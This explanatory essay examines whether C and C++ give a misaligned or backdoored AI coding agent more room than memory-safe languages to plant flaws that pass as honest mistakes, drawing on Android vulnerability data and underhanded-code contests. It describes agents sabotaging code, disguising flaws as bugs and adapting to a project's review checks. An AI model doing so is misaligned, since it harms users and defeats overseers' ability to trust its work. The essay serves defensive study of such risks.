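# Memory-unsafe languages and subtle sabotage by AI coding agents

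## Memory safety and the claim about AI coding agents

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory that it has reserved and not yet released. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Go, Python and Rust (outside blocks that a programmer marks "unsafe") enforce this by design. C and C++ do not, so they are memory-unsafe. Much of the software that other software depends on is written in C, including the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and Git.

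A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the intended memory, or uses memory after releasing it. Such errors cause many of the most serious software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency issued joint guidance that mainly advised switching to memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for this class of flaw.

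That advice is meant for honest programmers. AI models now write a large share of new code, often with little supervision. A model with hidden aims, or one that somebody has tampered with, might plant flaws on purpose. The claim examined here is that such a model would have more opportunities to do this unnoticed in C and C++ than in Rust, Go or Java.

### How a program uses memory

A program's memory is one long row of numbered bytes. The program reserves stretches of the row for data, such as twenty bytes for a surname. Programmers call such a stretch a buffer, or an array when it holds a series of similar items. A pointer is a variable that holds the number, or address, of a byte in the row.

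Some memory is reserved only while one function runs. It sits close to the program's own bookkeeping, which includes the address where execution should continue once the function ends. Other memory comes from a shared pool called the heap. A C programmer requests a block with `malloc` and releases it with `free`. An ordinary C pointer holds only the address of a block, with no record of where the block ends or whether the program has already released it.

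Out-of-bounds errors are possible because there is no record of where a block ends. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a simple example in which a programmer reserves an array for three identification numbers and then stores four. The fourth number overwrites whatever lies next to the array. That may be unused padding, in which case nothing visible happens, or another variable, which now holds a wrong value. In the worst case, an attacker who controls the written data replaces the return address and makes the program run instructions they choose. An out-of-bounds read changes nothing, but it can disclose data stored beyond the buffer.

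The other main kind of memory error is use after free. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-416*, an error handler releases a block of memory, and a logging function later prints from it. By then, the same bytes may have been reassigned to another part of the program, so a write through the old pointer would corrupt unrelated data. The remedy is to release the block only after its last use. Lecture slides from Vassar College call out-of-bounds errors "spatial" and errors such as use after free "temporal".

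### A missing length check

The classic mistake takes three lines of C. This version, from MITRE's *CWE-120*, asks for a surname and stores it:

```c
char last_name[20];
printf("Enter your last name: ");
scanf("%s", last_name);
```

The code `%s` makes `scanf` copy characters until it meets a space or the end of the line, with no upper limit. MITRE's sample input is a 24-character name. C marks the end of text with a zero byte, so the call writes 25 bytes into a 20-byte buffer, and the last five overwrite whatever follows in memory.

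The fix is to state a limit:

```c
scanf("%19s", last_name);
```

Nineteen characters and the zero byte fill the array exactly, and the rest of the name stays unread. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University gives the same correction for this error in a closely related function, in the rule *STR31-C. Guarantee that storage for strings has sufficient space for character data* of its C coding standard. SEI rates violations as high in severity and likely to occur. Its real-world examples include a 2021 vulnerability in Sudo that let a user run arbitrary code. Sudo is the program that grants administrator rights on most Linux systems.

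A programmer can make the same mistake in Rust. The following lines copy a name into a 20-byte array and, again, never check its length:

```rust
let mut last_name = [0u8; 20];
for (i, byte) in name.bytes().enumerate() {
    last_name[i] = byte;
}
```

The first twenty bytes fit in the array. At the twenty-first, Rust checks the index against the array's length, finds it out of range and stops the program with a message that the length is 20 but the index is 20. The Rust Book's *Unrecoverable Errors with panic!* calls this a panic, and by default the message includes the source line of the bad access. Writing `name.bytes().take(20)` in the loop fixes the mistake. If the compiler can tell in advance that an index is out of range, it does not build the program. Teaching material from Google shows this with a write to position 6 of a five-element array.

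So the missing check is still a bug in Rust. Anyone who can supply a long name can crash the program, which may matter a good deal for a server. But the program no longer writes into neighbouring memory, so an attacker can't use a long surname to take control of the machine. Rust's memory checks also don't prevent logic flaws, where code uses memory correctly but does the wrong thing, such as skipping a permission check.

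### Undefined behaviour, and why causes are hard to trace

In C, an out-of-bounds write is undefined behaviour, which means the standard "imposes no requirements" on what happens. The compiler may handle the write in any way, and the program does not have to stop.

C leaves the result of a bad array index undefined mostly because detecting one would add work at run time. Svoboda's *Undefined Behavior in the C Programming Language*, written for a study group of the C standards committee, explains that the compiled program would have to test every access and keep track of the valid range of every array. C's designers wanted speed and simplicity, and the language cannot define a result for an error that the program doesn't detect. Programmers are therefore responsible for preventing these errors, and in effect promise that they will never occur.

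Compilers rely on that promise. If a program writes to position `x` of a five-element array, the compiler may assume that `x` lies between 0 and 4. It may then delete a later test for whether `x` is too large, because the test looks redundant. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (Wheeler, 2020), a study for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describes a Linux kernel vulnerability in which a programmer read through a pointer before testing whether it was null. Since reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, the compiler silently removed the test. The fix was to put the test before the read.

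Svoboda notes that bugs of this sort often stay hidden at the low optimisation settings developers use for testing and debugging, and appear only in the faster build that reaches users. The program users run then lacks a check that is present in its source code.

Even when the compiler doesn't contribute to the problem, the effect of a memory-safety error can appear far from its cause. A stray write may damage a value that the program does not read until minutes later, in a function that another team wrote. In a use-after-free error, the line that misuses the memory may not be the one that needs fixing, because other code freed the memory too early, perhaps after confusion over which part of the program owned it. MITRE classifies use after free as a weakness that typically results from an earlier error.

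The C committee is reducing the amount of undefined behaviour in the language, but memory safety is the hard part. *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the committee had voted to remove undefined behaviour for 36 items in the next standard. The memory-safety items that are difficult or resource-intensive to detect would need new annotations in the source code, or a mode that programmers switch on. Programmers would have to adapt existing code before it could benefit from such a mode.

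Meanwhile, developers rely on tools to find memory errors. A sanitizer monitors a running program and stops it on detecting a memory error. The best known, AddressSanitizer, roughly halves a program's speed, so most teams use it only in testing. It reports the bad access, not the mistake that led to it, and it can catch only errors that an input triggers. Fuzzing looks for such inputs by running the program on many generated ones. Static analysis checks source code for faults without running it, typically by tracing how outside data could reach a dangerous operation.

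### Coding agents, sabotage and honest mistakes

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, writes and tests code in a repository (a project's shared store of source files) with little supervision. It uses tools to open and edit files and run commands, then reads any compiler errors and tries again. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used such agents daily at work, and a statement from Google that agents generate 75% of its new code. According to the paper, developers review a shrinking share of what the agents produce.

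A misaligned agent pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 treats this as a threat worth planning for, because models that write large amounts of critical code could "insert and exploit cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The most worrying case in its analysis is a model with coherent misaligned goals, which would pursue the same aim across many situations and take care to hide it.

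A backdoored agent is one that someone has trained or altered to misbehave when a chosen cue appears. It otherwise works normally. The hostile aim is that person's rather than the agent's, and they might, for instance, have slipped poisoned examples into the training data. The difference hardly matters to a reviewer, because either kind of agent may submit months of good work and then one bad change.

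From here on, "sabotage" means a flaw put into code on purpose. Anthropic's definition is broader and includes harm that a model causes inadvertently. The narrower sense suits a question about concealment, because an agent that makes an honest mistake has nothing to conceal.

Honest agents can make serious mistakes in C and C++. Sun and colleagues took five widely used C and C++ projects, removed code at places where a memory-safety vulnerability had once existed, and asked agents to fill the gap from a short description. They ran each of 20 tasks in two versions of the project, identical except that similar code elsewhere was more secure in one. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. Nobody had given these agents a hidden aim. When asked to explain their faulty solutions, the agents pointed to existing code they had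 followed in 76.5% of cases. When asked to review the same work for bugs, they found the vulnerability 69.9% of the time. The agents often wrote flaws they could recognise, as one would expect of a saboteur, but they did so because they were imitating existing code.

Underhanded code is source code written to do a specific harmful thing while looking correct to a reviewer. It differs from obfuscated code, which is openly hard to read. Wheeler left obfuscated code out of his study because a reviewer who cannot follow a program can reject it for that reason alone. He found that many published samples of underhanded code both did harm and looked correct by imitating mistakes that programmers in the language commonly make.

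### The claim in four premises

The claim that memory-unsafe languages give a sabotaging agent more room rests on four premises. Compared with a memory-safe language, a memory-unsafe language

1. allows more flaws;
2. makes flaws harder to detect;
3. lets sabotage pass more easily as a mistake;
4. makes a single flaw more damaging.

C allows more kinds of flaws than memory-safe languages do, almost by definition. A programmer can skip a permission check as easily in C as in Java, but C also allows memory-safety errors. Determining how many of these errors real code contains requires vulnerability statistics. The boundary between the two groups of languages is also not strict, since Rust has unsafe blocks and MITRE warns that a safe language's interfaces to C code can still overflow. Svoboda objects to the labels themselves because a specification is neither safe nor unsafe and a C compiler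 is free to add every check that Rust has. That is correct, but the popular C compilers, for which agents write code, leave those checks out by default.

The argument about detection is much less one-sided. Undefined behaviour and the distance between cause and effect make memory-safety errors hard to trace by reading code, though Svoboda argues that C's simplicity makes its problems easier to spot that way. A write past the end of an array is wrong in any program, so a sanitizer can flag it without knowing what the author intended. A tool can recognise a missing permission check only if somebody has told it who should have permission. Compared with other flaws, memory-safety errors may well be harder for people to see but easier for tools to catch.

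Whether sabotage can pass as a mistake depends on the base rate, which is how often the same kind of flaw appears in code written in good faith. Suppose a saboteur would leave a certain flaw in one change out of two, and honest agents leave it in one out of a hundred. Finding the flaw then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 50. If honest agents left it in only one change out of ten thousand, finding it would multiply the odds by 5,000. Common flaws are therefore easier to pass off as mistakes, and missing length checks are common in C. But forgotten permission checks are also common in web applications, so the premise holds only if a memory-safety error is the more believable mistake of the two.

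An attacker who can write to memory at will may be able to run any code and so bypass every permission rule in the program. MITRE notes that buffer overflows can often be used to subvert any other security service. But many memory-safety errors only crash the program, and turning one into a working attack takes skill, whereas a skipped permission check may expose the data directly.

The four premises and the claim they support are all comparative. The question is how much worse an agent's sabotage could be in C than the same agent's sabotage would be in Rust, Go or Java, so evidence that C is dangerous does not settle it. A saboteur needs only one flaw that works, and would presumably choose the best one available. What matters is therefore how much better the best flaw in C is than the best flaw in the safer language. If a logic flaw available in both languages is as hard to notice, as easy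 to excuse as a mistake and as harmful as any buffer overflow, C offers no advantage, however many overflows C programs contain. C could even be worse for the saboteur if a project constantly fuzzes its C code but reviews its Java code only briefly. An advantage on one premise can also be offset by a disadvantage on another, since a very damaging flaw is of little use to a saboteur if a routine test exposes it.

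Figures for different languages are also not always comparable. Sun and colleagues ran a companion experiment on web applications in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, where insecure neighbouring code lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4 percentage points on average, against 35.4 in C and C++. This tenfold gap can't be attributed to language, because the experiments differed in other ways. The web figure compares insecure neighbouring code with none, while the C and C++ figure compares insecure code with secure code. The C and C++ tasks were also set at places where a vulnerability had already occurred, and the web tasks tested for other kinds of flaw. A direct test of the claim would give one agent the same task and the same hidden aim in two languages, hold the reviewers and tools to the same budget, and count the sabotage that got past them.

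## How many flaws memory-unsafe code contains, and how serious they are

People who argue for leaving C and C++ usually cite the figure that about 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety errors. That figure is a share of the flaws found in particular products, so it can't show that those products had more flaws than they would have had in another language. It therefore doesn't establish the first premise, that memory-unsafe languages allow more flaws.

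### Where the 70% comes from

The 70% figure has two main sources. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) reports that memory-safety errors made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities that the company fixed and listed each year in the CVE catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public register of known flaws). That proportion had barely changed in over a decade, despite code review, training and static analysis. Chromium's *Memory safety* (Chromium is the open-source project behind the Chrome browser) covers only bugs of high or critical severity in the version that most people use. Around 70% of the 912 such bugs since 2015 were memory-safety errors, and half of those errors were use after free.

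Others have since repeated the number. Google (2024) applied it more broadly, to severe vulnerabilities in memory-unsafe codebases generally. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a paper on a processor design that enforces memory safety in hardware, still relies on Microsoft's 2019 analysis. Android's undated page *Memory safety* puts the share at over 60% of high-severity vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone operating system.

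None of these figures comes with a comparison to similar code in a memory-safe language. Suppose a C program has 70 memory-safety errors and 30 logic flaws. Switching to Java would cut the total by 70% if the Java version had the same 30 logic flaws, but wouldn't reduce it at all if the Java version had 100. Memory-safety errors make up 70% of the C program's flaws in either case, so that figure alone doesn't show how many flaws switching would remove.

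### Android before and after the switch

Data from Android come closer to a comparison. Around 2019, its developers began writing new code in memory-safe languages but left most of the old C and C++ in place. Google (2022) and a later post on Android, Google (2024), give the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in the years that followed and their share of all vulnerabilities. From these we can calculate the number of other vulnerabilities.

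| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |

The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell by 84% in five years, although most of its code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. The total number of vulnerabilities only halved, because the number of other flaws rose. Researchers may have looked harder for logic flaws as memory errors became scarce, or programmers may have introduced more logic flaws as the system grew. Either way, the fall in the share of vulnerabilities that involve memory safety overstates the fall in the total.

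Google doesn't attribute the whole fall to the change of language. Over the same years, it also extended its fuzzing and put more memory-checking tools on phones. But it argues that these can't account for most of the fall, since other projects adopted similar tools without a similar shift.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported in November 2025 that memory-safety errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. That is Google's latest annual figure, but it is hard to extend to 2026. Android's November 2026 bulletin lists 216 vulnerabilities, 23 of them critical, according to *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026). The bulletins averaged about 20 vulnerabilities a month in 2022, though the 2026 total includes flaws in chipmakers' components and the two counts may not include the same kinds of flaws.

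*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and which types are found. Monthly CVE disclosures across the industry rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026), which reports on the same research. Half of the flaws that AI probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. The researchers attribute this difference largely to the targets people choose for their AI agents, such as sensitive privilege boundaries. A change during 2026 in the share of flaws that involve memory safety could therefore reflect a change in how people search as easily as a change in the code.

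### Flaws per million lines

Counting flaws per million lines of code allows a more direct comparison than giving a share. Vander Stoep reports 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Android's Rust code, against close to 1,000 for its C and C++. The ratio is about 5,000, which Vander Stoep describes more cautiously as a reduction of more than 1,000 times.

The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in roughly 5 million lines of code. That flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in the unsafe Rust code of CrabbyAVIF, a program that decodes AVIF images. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reported that it had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 and could have let an attacker run code remotely. Google fixed it before any public release, so Vander Stoep calls it a near miss. Counting only flaws that reached users would have given a density of zero.

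One event is thin evidence for a rate. If flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a 95% range can be worked out from the count of one:

- At the low end, an expected 0.025 flaws would produce one or more with a probability of 2.5%.
- At the high end, an expected 5.57 flaws would produce one or none with the same probability.

Dividing both by 5 million lines gives a range of about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even at 1.1, the density in C and C++ would be about 900 times higher, so the gap would still be large if Google had happened to find four flaws instead of one.

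The figure of 1,000 per million lines for C and C++ is more doubtful. Google reported in 2022 that "many" of Android's C and C++ components had a historical density above one vulnerability per thousand lines, and named media, Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payment) as examples. Those components process data from outside the phone, so researchers have good reason to examine them closely. The average over all of Android's C and C++ may well be lower. If it were 100 per million, the ratio at the top of the Rust range would be about 90.

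Most speculation about Rust concerns its unsafe blocks, which make up about 4% of Android's Rust code, or about 200,000 lines. If those lines were as prone to memory errors as the C and C++ figure implies, they should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities by now, but Google knows of one. More may appear, since researchers are now using AI to search Rust itself, and Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports memory-safety bugs even in its standard library. However, it would take a great many such finds to approach the C and C++ rate.

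### Newer code, different components, different teams

Android's Rust code is much newer than most of its C and C++, which affects the comparison in two ways. New code contains more undiscovered flaws per line than old code, which people have been repairing for years. But people have also had less time to find the flaws in new code, and the densities above count only known flaws.

Google describes the lifetimes of vulnerabilities as exponential, which means that after t years a fraction e^(−t/λ) of the original flaws remains undiscovered, where λ is the average lifetime. It estimates that five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 3.4 to 7.4 times lower than new code, which implies an average lifetime of 2.5 to 4.1 years. Two years seems a reasonable assumption for the average age of a line of Android's Rust, given that the total grew from 1.5 million lines in late 2022 to 5 million in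 late 2025. In that case, between 39% and 55% of its flaws would have been found, and the true density would be 1.8 to 2.6 times the observed one.

With the values least favourable to Rust, it would have 2.9 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines (1.1 times 2.6), while C and C++ would have 100, more than 30 times as many. The headline ratio could therefore be much too high, and Rust would still have far fewer memory-safety errors.

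Differences between components are harder to quantify. Google did not choose at random which parts of Android to write in Rust. The Rust components include the store for cryptographic keys, the ultra-wideband radio software and the virtualisation framework. These are low-level and sensitive, and developers would otherwise have written them in C++, so Rust was not limited to easy work. But a new component also benefits from a fresh design, whereas much of the C++ has grown over many years.

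The people writing and reviewing the code may also differ. Early Rust adopters could be more careful than average, and reviewers give unsafe blocks extra scrutiny. When Google measured the development process, it tried to reduce this problem by comparing changes of similar size from its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. Among medium and large changes, developers withdrew accepted Rust changes about a quarter as often as accepted C++ changes. Rust changes also needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review.

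The rollback rate reflects more than memory errors, since a team may withdraw a change because of a logic flaw, a crash or poor performance. If Rust merely replaced memory errors with other mistakes, its rollback rate would probably be closer to that of C++. However, memory errors cause many ordinary crashes, so part of the fourfold difference could simply reflect Rust's lower rate of memory errors. The rollback rate is also a poor measure of security, since a subtle vulnerability may never cause enough trouble for a team to withdraw the change.

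Shorter review benefits an honest team, but it could also help a saboteur if reviewers are giving the code less attention because they trust the language. Reviewers may instead need less time because the compiler has already checked some of what they would otherwise check themselves. Vander Stoep suggests that growing expertise explains much of the improvement between 2023 and 2024, but that is speculation.

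Translating the same program from one language to the other avoids most of these problems. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) translated interpreters, which are programs that run code written in other languages, and then tested the Rust versions on inputs known to trigger vulnerabilities in the C originals. None of the memory-safety vulnerabilities led to memory corruption in the Rust versions, which ran cleanly, exited in a controlled way or failed with a less dangerous error, such as running out of memory. Two denial-of-service flaws remained, both caused by functions that call themselves until the program runs out of stack space.

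The translation experiment holds the program's purpose and components constant, which Android's figures can't do. But it started from flaws that people had already found in C, so it measures the flaws Rust removes and not any that a translator might add. Together with the Android data, it is strong evidence that C and C++ allow a large class of flaws that safe Rust almost eliminates. The evidence on the total number of flaws is weaker, but none of it suggests that code in memory-safe languages has enough extra logic flaws to offset this reduction.

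### How severe memory-safety errors are

Android's 2022 data best supports the fourth premise, that a memory-unsafe language makes a single flaw more damaging. Memory-safety errors were 36% of the vulnerabilities in that year's security bulletins, but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of the remotely exploitable ones. A memory-safety error was about 11 times as likely as another flaw to be critical, and about 14 times as likely to be remotely exploitable. Over the previous few years, memory-safety errors also made up 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used.

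Google explains the difference by what each kind of flaw gives an attacker. Bypassing a permission check usually exposes particular information or functions, and usually only to someone whose code is already running on the phone. An attacker who takes control of a process through a memory error gets everything that process can reach, including ways to attack other processes. Attackers can also chain several memory errors, and most exploit chains Google has seen include at least one.

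But part of the difference comes from where each language is used. Most of the functions that Android offers to apps are in Java, so exploiting a flaw there tends to require an app on the phone. C and C++ code handles Bluetooth signals and media files, which can come from a stranger. A logic flaw in the Bluetooth code might be remotely exploitable too. The figures don't separate the effects of language and component, so they can't show that a saboteur with access to one component would do 11 times better with a memory error.

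According to The Hacker News, Google also bases critical ratings on the assumption that an attacker has bypassed Android's built-in protections or that someone has turned them off. Google rated the worst flaw in the November 2026 bulletin on that basis. The flaw, an overflow in C++ code, could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its owner. Google knew of no attacks using it when the bulletin came out.

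### Hardened allocators and memory tagging

Those protections can make a large difference. A hardened allocator is software that hands out heap memory in a way that limits the harm from errors. Android's default allocator, Scudo, puts guard pages around larger blocks. The program may not access these stretches of memory, so an overflow that runs into one crashes the program before it can damage other data.

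Scudo made the CrabbyAVIF overflow impossible to exploit. It also helped Google find the flaw by turning silent corruption into a visible crash. However, the crash reports did not make clear that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response. Scudo is not yet mandatory for every maker of Android phones, so the flaw could have been more dangerous on some devices.

Hardware memory tagging, one of the measures Chromium lists, covers smaller stretches of memory. On Arm processors that support it, every 16 bytes of memory can have a four-bit tag, and a pointer carries the tag of the memory it should point to. If the two tags differ when the program uses the pointer, the processor can stop the program. Tagging also catches many uses of released memory, because the allocator can change a block's tag when releasing it. There are only sixteen possible tags, so a bad access will sometimes match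 by chance, but an attacker who needs several attempts will probably cause crashes.

Combining defences can bring C close to the safety of a memory-safe language. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) considers Checked C, an extension of C with bounds checking, together with security-focused allocators. The combination covers five of six categories of memory-safety error, and those five contain 99.8% of the recorded vulnerabilities in the kinds of weakness under study. The remaining 0.2% hardly matters for honest mistakes, but it could matter more for sabotage, because a saboteur does not have to pick a common kind of flaw.

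Google itself is wary of relying on such measures. It notes that they make exploits harder to build but place a continuing burden on the teams that use them. Where many flaws are available, attackers can combine them to get around defences, including those designed against memory errors. Chromium runs risky code in a sandbox, which restricts what a compromised process can do, but the project reports that it is reaching the limits of this approach because each additional process uses memory and other resources.

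These defences make a memory error less reliable for a saboteur. A flaw that would give full control on one system may only crash a program on another, and a crash can prompt an investigation. A missing permission check doesn't have this drawback, because it involves no memory error for an allocator or memory tagging to detect.

### Harm without memory corruption

Flaws other than memory-safety errors can also do serious harm in real attacks. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix is publicly available. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 of them in 2025, and only about 35% were memory-safety errors. Many of the others were command injections, where a program passes an outsider's text to the operating system as an instruction, or flaws that let attackers skip a login or permission check. Charrier and colleagues point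 out that injection often lets attackers run code reliably without a complex memory-corruption exploit.

In October 2024, Google estimated that memory-safety errors made up 75% of the vulnerabilities used in zero-day exploits, about twice the 2025 share. The two figures may not be comparable, because the earlier one comes from an internal analysis that may have covered different products. The share depends heavily on which products are attacked. Nearly half of the 2025 zero-days affected business software and appliances, where injection and weak permission checks are common. Use after free remained one of the main ways to attack browsers and the core of operating systems.

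Individual cases support the same point. In early 2026 attackers exploited a command injection flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products within four days of its disclosure. Exploiting it required no login, and Markovic reports that the attackers went on to gain higher privileges, steal data and install malware. In May 2026 The Next Web described a zero-day exploit that attackers had built with AI, which also used a logic flaw.

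The fourth premise therefore holds better for some kinds of software than others. In a phone's media decoder or a browser, a memory error is often the most damaging flaw available. In a web-facing business product, a command injection or a skipped login check can give an attacker as much control with less effort, and a programmer can write either one in Java, Go or Rust.

### Flaws that somebody chose

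Nearly all of these figures count honest mistakes. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) attributes most of the vulnerabilities it fixes to developers "inadvertently inserting memory corruption bugs". The figures also come largely from code that people wrote, and AI agents may make such errors at a different rate. Successful sabotage is missing from the data because the counts include only flaws that someone has noticed.

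The number of accidental flaws in a given amount of code matters less to a saboteur, who can choose which flaw to insert, than to a company choosing a language. Most accidental vulnerabilities do little harm. Attackers were seen using about one in 431 of those disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. A saboteur would want a serious flaw, which need not be a memory-safety error. Such errors made up most of Android's critical vulnerabilities in 2022, but 14% were of other kinds.

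## What underhanded-code contests show about human review

The second premise is that a memory-unsafe language makes flaws harder to detect. For human readers, the closest thing to a test of this is a series of programming contests that began in 2004. Contestants wrote programs that looked correct but did something harmful, and judges read them. The results leave little doubt that a short C program can hide a flaw from an expert, but it is much less clear that memory-safety errors are the reason.

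### The contests and their rules

Daniel Horn organised the earliest such contest that Wheeler could find, the Obfuscated V Contest, around the 2004 US presidential election. In *Obfuscated Vote Counting Contest* (2004), Horn traced the idea to scandals over electronic voting and to an older contest for unreadable C code. Entrants wrote a short program, in C or a close relative, that counted votes for Kerry, Bush, Nader and "other" and got the result wrong in some candidate's favour. One category was for programs that counted correctly until election day, and the other was for programs that could miscount on any day. Under the rules in Horn's *The Obfuscated V contest* (2004), judges read the entries, picked the one that looked most correct and checked whether it miscounted. It won if it did, and otherwise the judges went on to the next.

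Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, took up the idea with the Underhanded C Contest. He ran it from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015, setting a new task each year. In the contest's *FAQ*, he says he was impressed that a program for counting characters could fail on one particular day and so escape notice in testing.

| Year | What the program had to do covertly | Kind of flaw that won |
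|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Put a hidden fingerprint in each image | Pointer misuse; uninitialised memory (joint winners) |
| 2006 | Run very slowly on one operating system | Inefficient loop |
| 2007 | Encrypt a small share of files weakly | Memory overwrite |
| 2008 | Leave blacked-out parts of an image recoverable | Logic flaw |
| 2009 | Misroute a piece of luggage | Typing slip leading to a memory overwrite |
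| 2013 | Give one user access to strangers' accounts | Memory overwrite |
| 2014 | Let people notice that they were under surveillance | Memory overwrite |
| 2015 | Accept a fake nuclear warhead as real | Data read as the wrong type |

The 2015 task came from a real problem in arms control, where an inspector may have to trust software that the inspected country helped to write. The sponsor, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, noted in its announcement of the winner, *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, that there were no standards for writing or reviewing such code.

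Craver gave more points to short, readable programs, since a long one has more room to hide something. He also rewarded flaws that the author could explain away. The Underhanded C Contest (2007) gave extra points if the error "looks like an innocent bug rather than deliberate miscoding", and *The 2009 challenge* (Underhanded C Contest, 2009) gave them for a flaw that could pass as a "newbie coding mistake". In 2015, entrants had to put their explanation in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without it. The contest also gave some points for humour and spite, which a real saboteur would hardly care about.

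Craver chose C partly for what it lets a programmer do to memory. He explains in the FAQ that the contest isn't about Java because C offers "plentiful opportunities to mess everything up at the hardware level". The Underhanded C Contest's *About* page calls C ideal for the purpose and gives overwriting data on the stack as an example. However, the rules of the Underhanded C Contest (2015) scored errors of human perception, such as mistaking one character for another, as highly as errors based on pointers.

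### What expert readers missed

Neither Horn nor Craver measured how often reviewers miss a flaw. Their judges knew that every entry was supposed to be malicious. A reviewer on a real project reads mostly honest code and gets no such warning, so in that respect the judges had the easier job.

The judges still found the bugs hard to spot. Craver (2015), in *2014 Winners*, describes staring at one extremely short and readable entry without finding the bug. In the results for the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2013 Challenge* (2013), he says that some of the more than 40 submissions came without any hint about their bugs, and that one runner-up's program still confuses him.

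Wheeler had a similar experience with Horn's entries. Horn had published a one-line explanation of each, which Wheeler used to look for the exact lines that caused the flaw. Four of the explanations were wrong, misleading or incomplete. One pointed to a harmless oddity and missed the real flaw. Another left out a compiler command without which the program was correct. A third described an attack that the posted program didn't contain, and the fourth was so loosely worded that it suggested the wrong error. Wheeler concludes that a flaw can be hard to find even for someone who knows it is there and has a hint about its nature. None of the four cases involved an out-of-bounds access.

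The search became easier as he went on. That could be because he read the entries roughly from hardest to easiest, but he suspects that practice helped too. If so, reviewers of critical code could train on entries like these.

*Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004) describes an exercise closer to real review. Student teams at Rice University planted malicious code in an electronic voting program, then searched their classmates' source code for planted code. Bannet and colleagues report that the project revealed how much damage individuals could do, but also that finding such weaknesses is feasible.

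*2006 Underhanded C Contest* (2006), a post on the security blog Shostack + Friends, describes hidden malicious code as "a lot harder" to detect than buffer overflows, though probably rarer. The blogger had spent much time discussing the threat with company executives. The comparison fits the idea that a saboteur can hide logic flaws more easily than memory errors. However, the blogger was presumably thinking of accidental overflows, and a saboteur can plant overflows too.

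### Wheeler's forty samples

Wheeler knew of nobody who had measured defences against underhanded code before his 2020 study. He started with Horn's contest because it was the earliest set of samples available. All of its judged entries were public, whereas Craver's site shows the winners and a selection of others. He excluded the one posted program that contained no attack, which left 40 samples in C and C++.

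By his count, 5 of them relied on reading or writing outside the intended memory. Another 9 relied on macros, which are rules that replace text in the source before the compiler processes it. Seven used look-alike characters, such as a lowercase L and the digit 1. Two hid code in a comment, and two confused the operators `=` and `==`. The other 15 used various errors that fit none of these groups.

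Wheeler then selected five simple countermeasures and worked out which samples each would catch. The entries in his appendix add up as follows:

| Countermeasure | Samples caught | Caught by this one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings | 15 | 7 |
| Strict limits on macros | 9 | 5 |
| A ban on easily confused names | 8 | 6 |
| AddressSanitizer | 5 | 2 |
| Syntax colouring and forced reformatting of comments | 2 | 1 |

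Together, the five countermeasures caught 30 of the 40 samples, including all five that relied on out-of-bounds access. One more should have triggered a compiler warning, but the warning had a bug, which Wheeler reported. He judged that six of the remaining nine would look suspicious to a reviewer, for example because of their unusual format or an odd amount of repetition. The other three (7.5% of the samples) were neither suspicious nor detectable by the countermeasures, and he suggests additional checks for them.

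These numbers are encouraging for defenders, but they have large limitations. Wheeler chose the countermeasures after seeing the samples. He acknowledges this objection but says he only wanted to show that a few simple measures can often work. He ran the compiler warnings on every sample, and they caught 15. For lack of time, he inferred the sanitizer's results from how the tool works. Three of the five out-of-bounds programs were in the election-day category, so a test on an ordinary date might not have triggered any error for the sanitizer to report. The ban on confusing names was also hypothetical, since Wheeler determined what a tool would find if somebody wrote one. He also decided what looked suspicious, and he had written two of the samples.

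Horn's entrants were also trying to fool human judges and had little reason to prepare for Wheeler's countermeasures. Later contestants did better against tools. Craver says all the entries he published from the 2007 contest survived compiler warnings and looked innocent under syntax colouring. The 75% catch rate therefore applies to attackers who had not adapted. An AI agent that knew which checks a project ran might be caught considerably less often. Wheeler expects some adaptation and recommends that defenders publish some countermeasures but keep the details of others private.

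The samples were also small, self-contained programs. A change to a real project may interact with thousands of other files, which makes it harder to review. But contestants could design a whole program around their flaw, while an agent editing existing code has to work within its structure.

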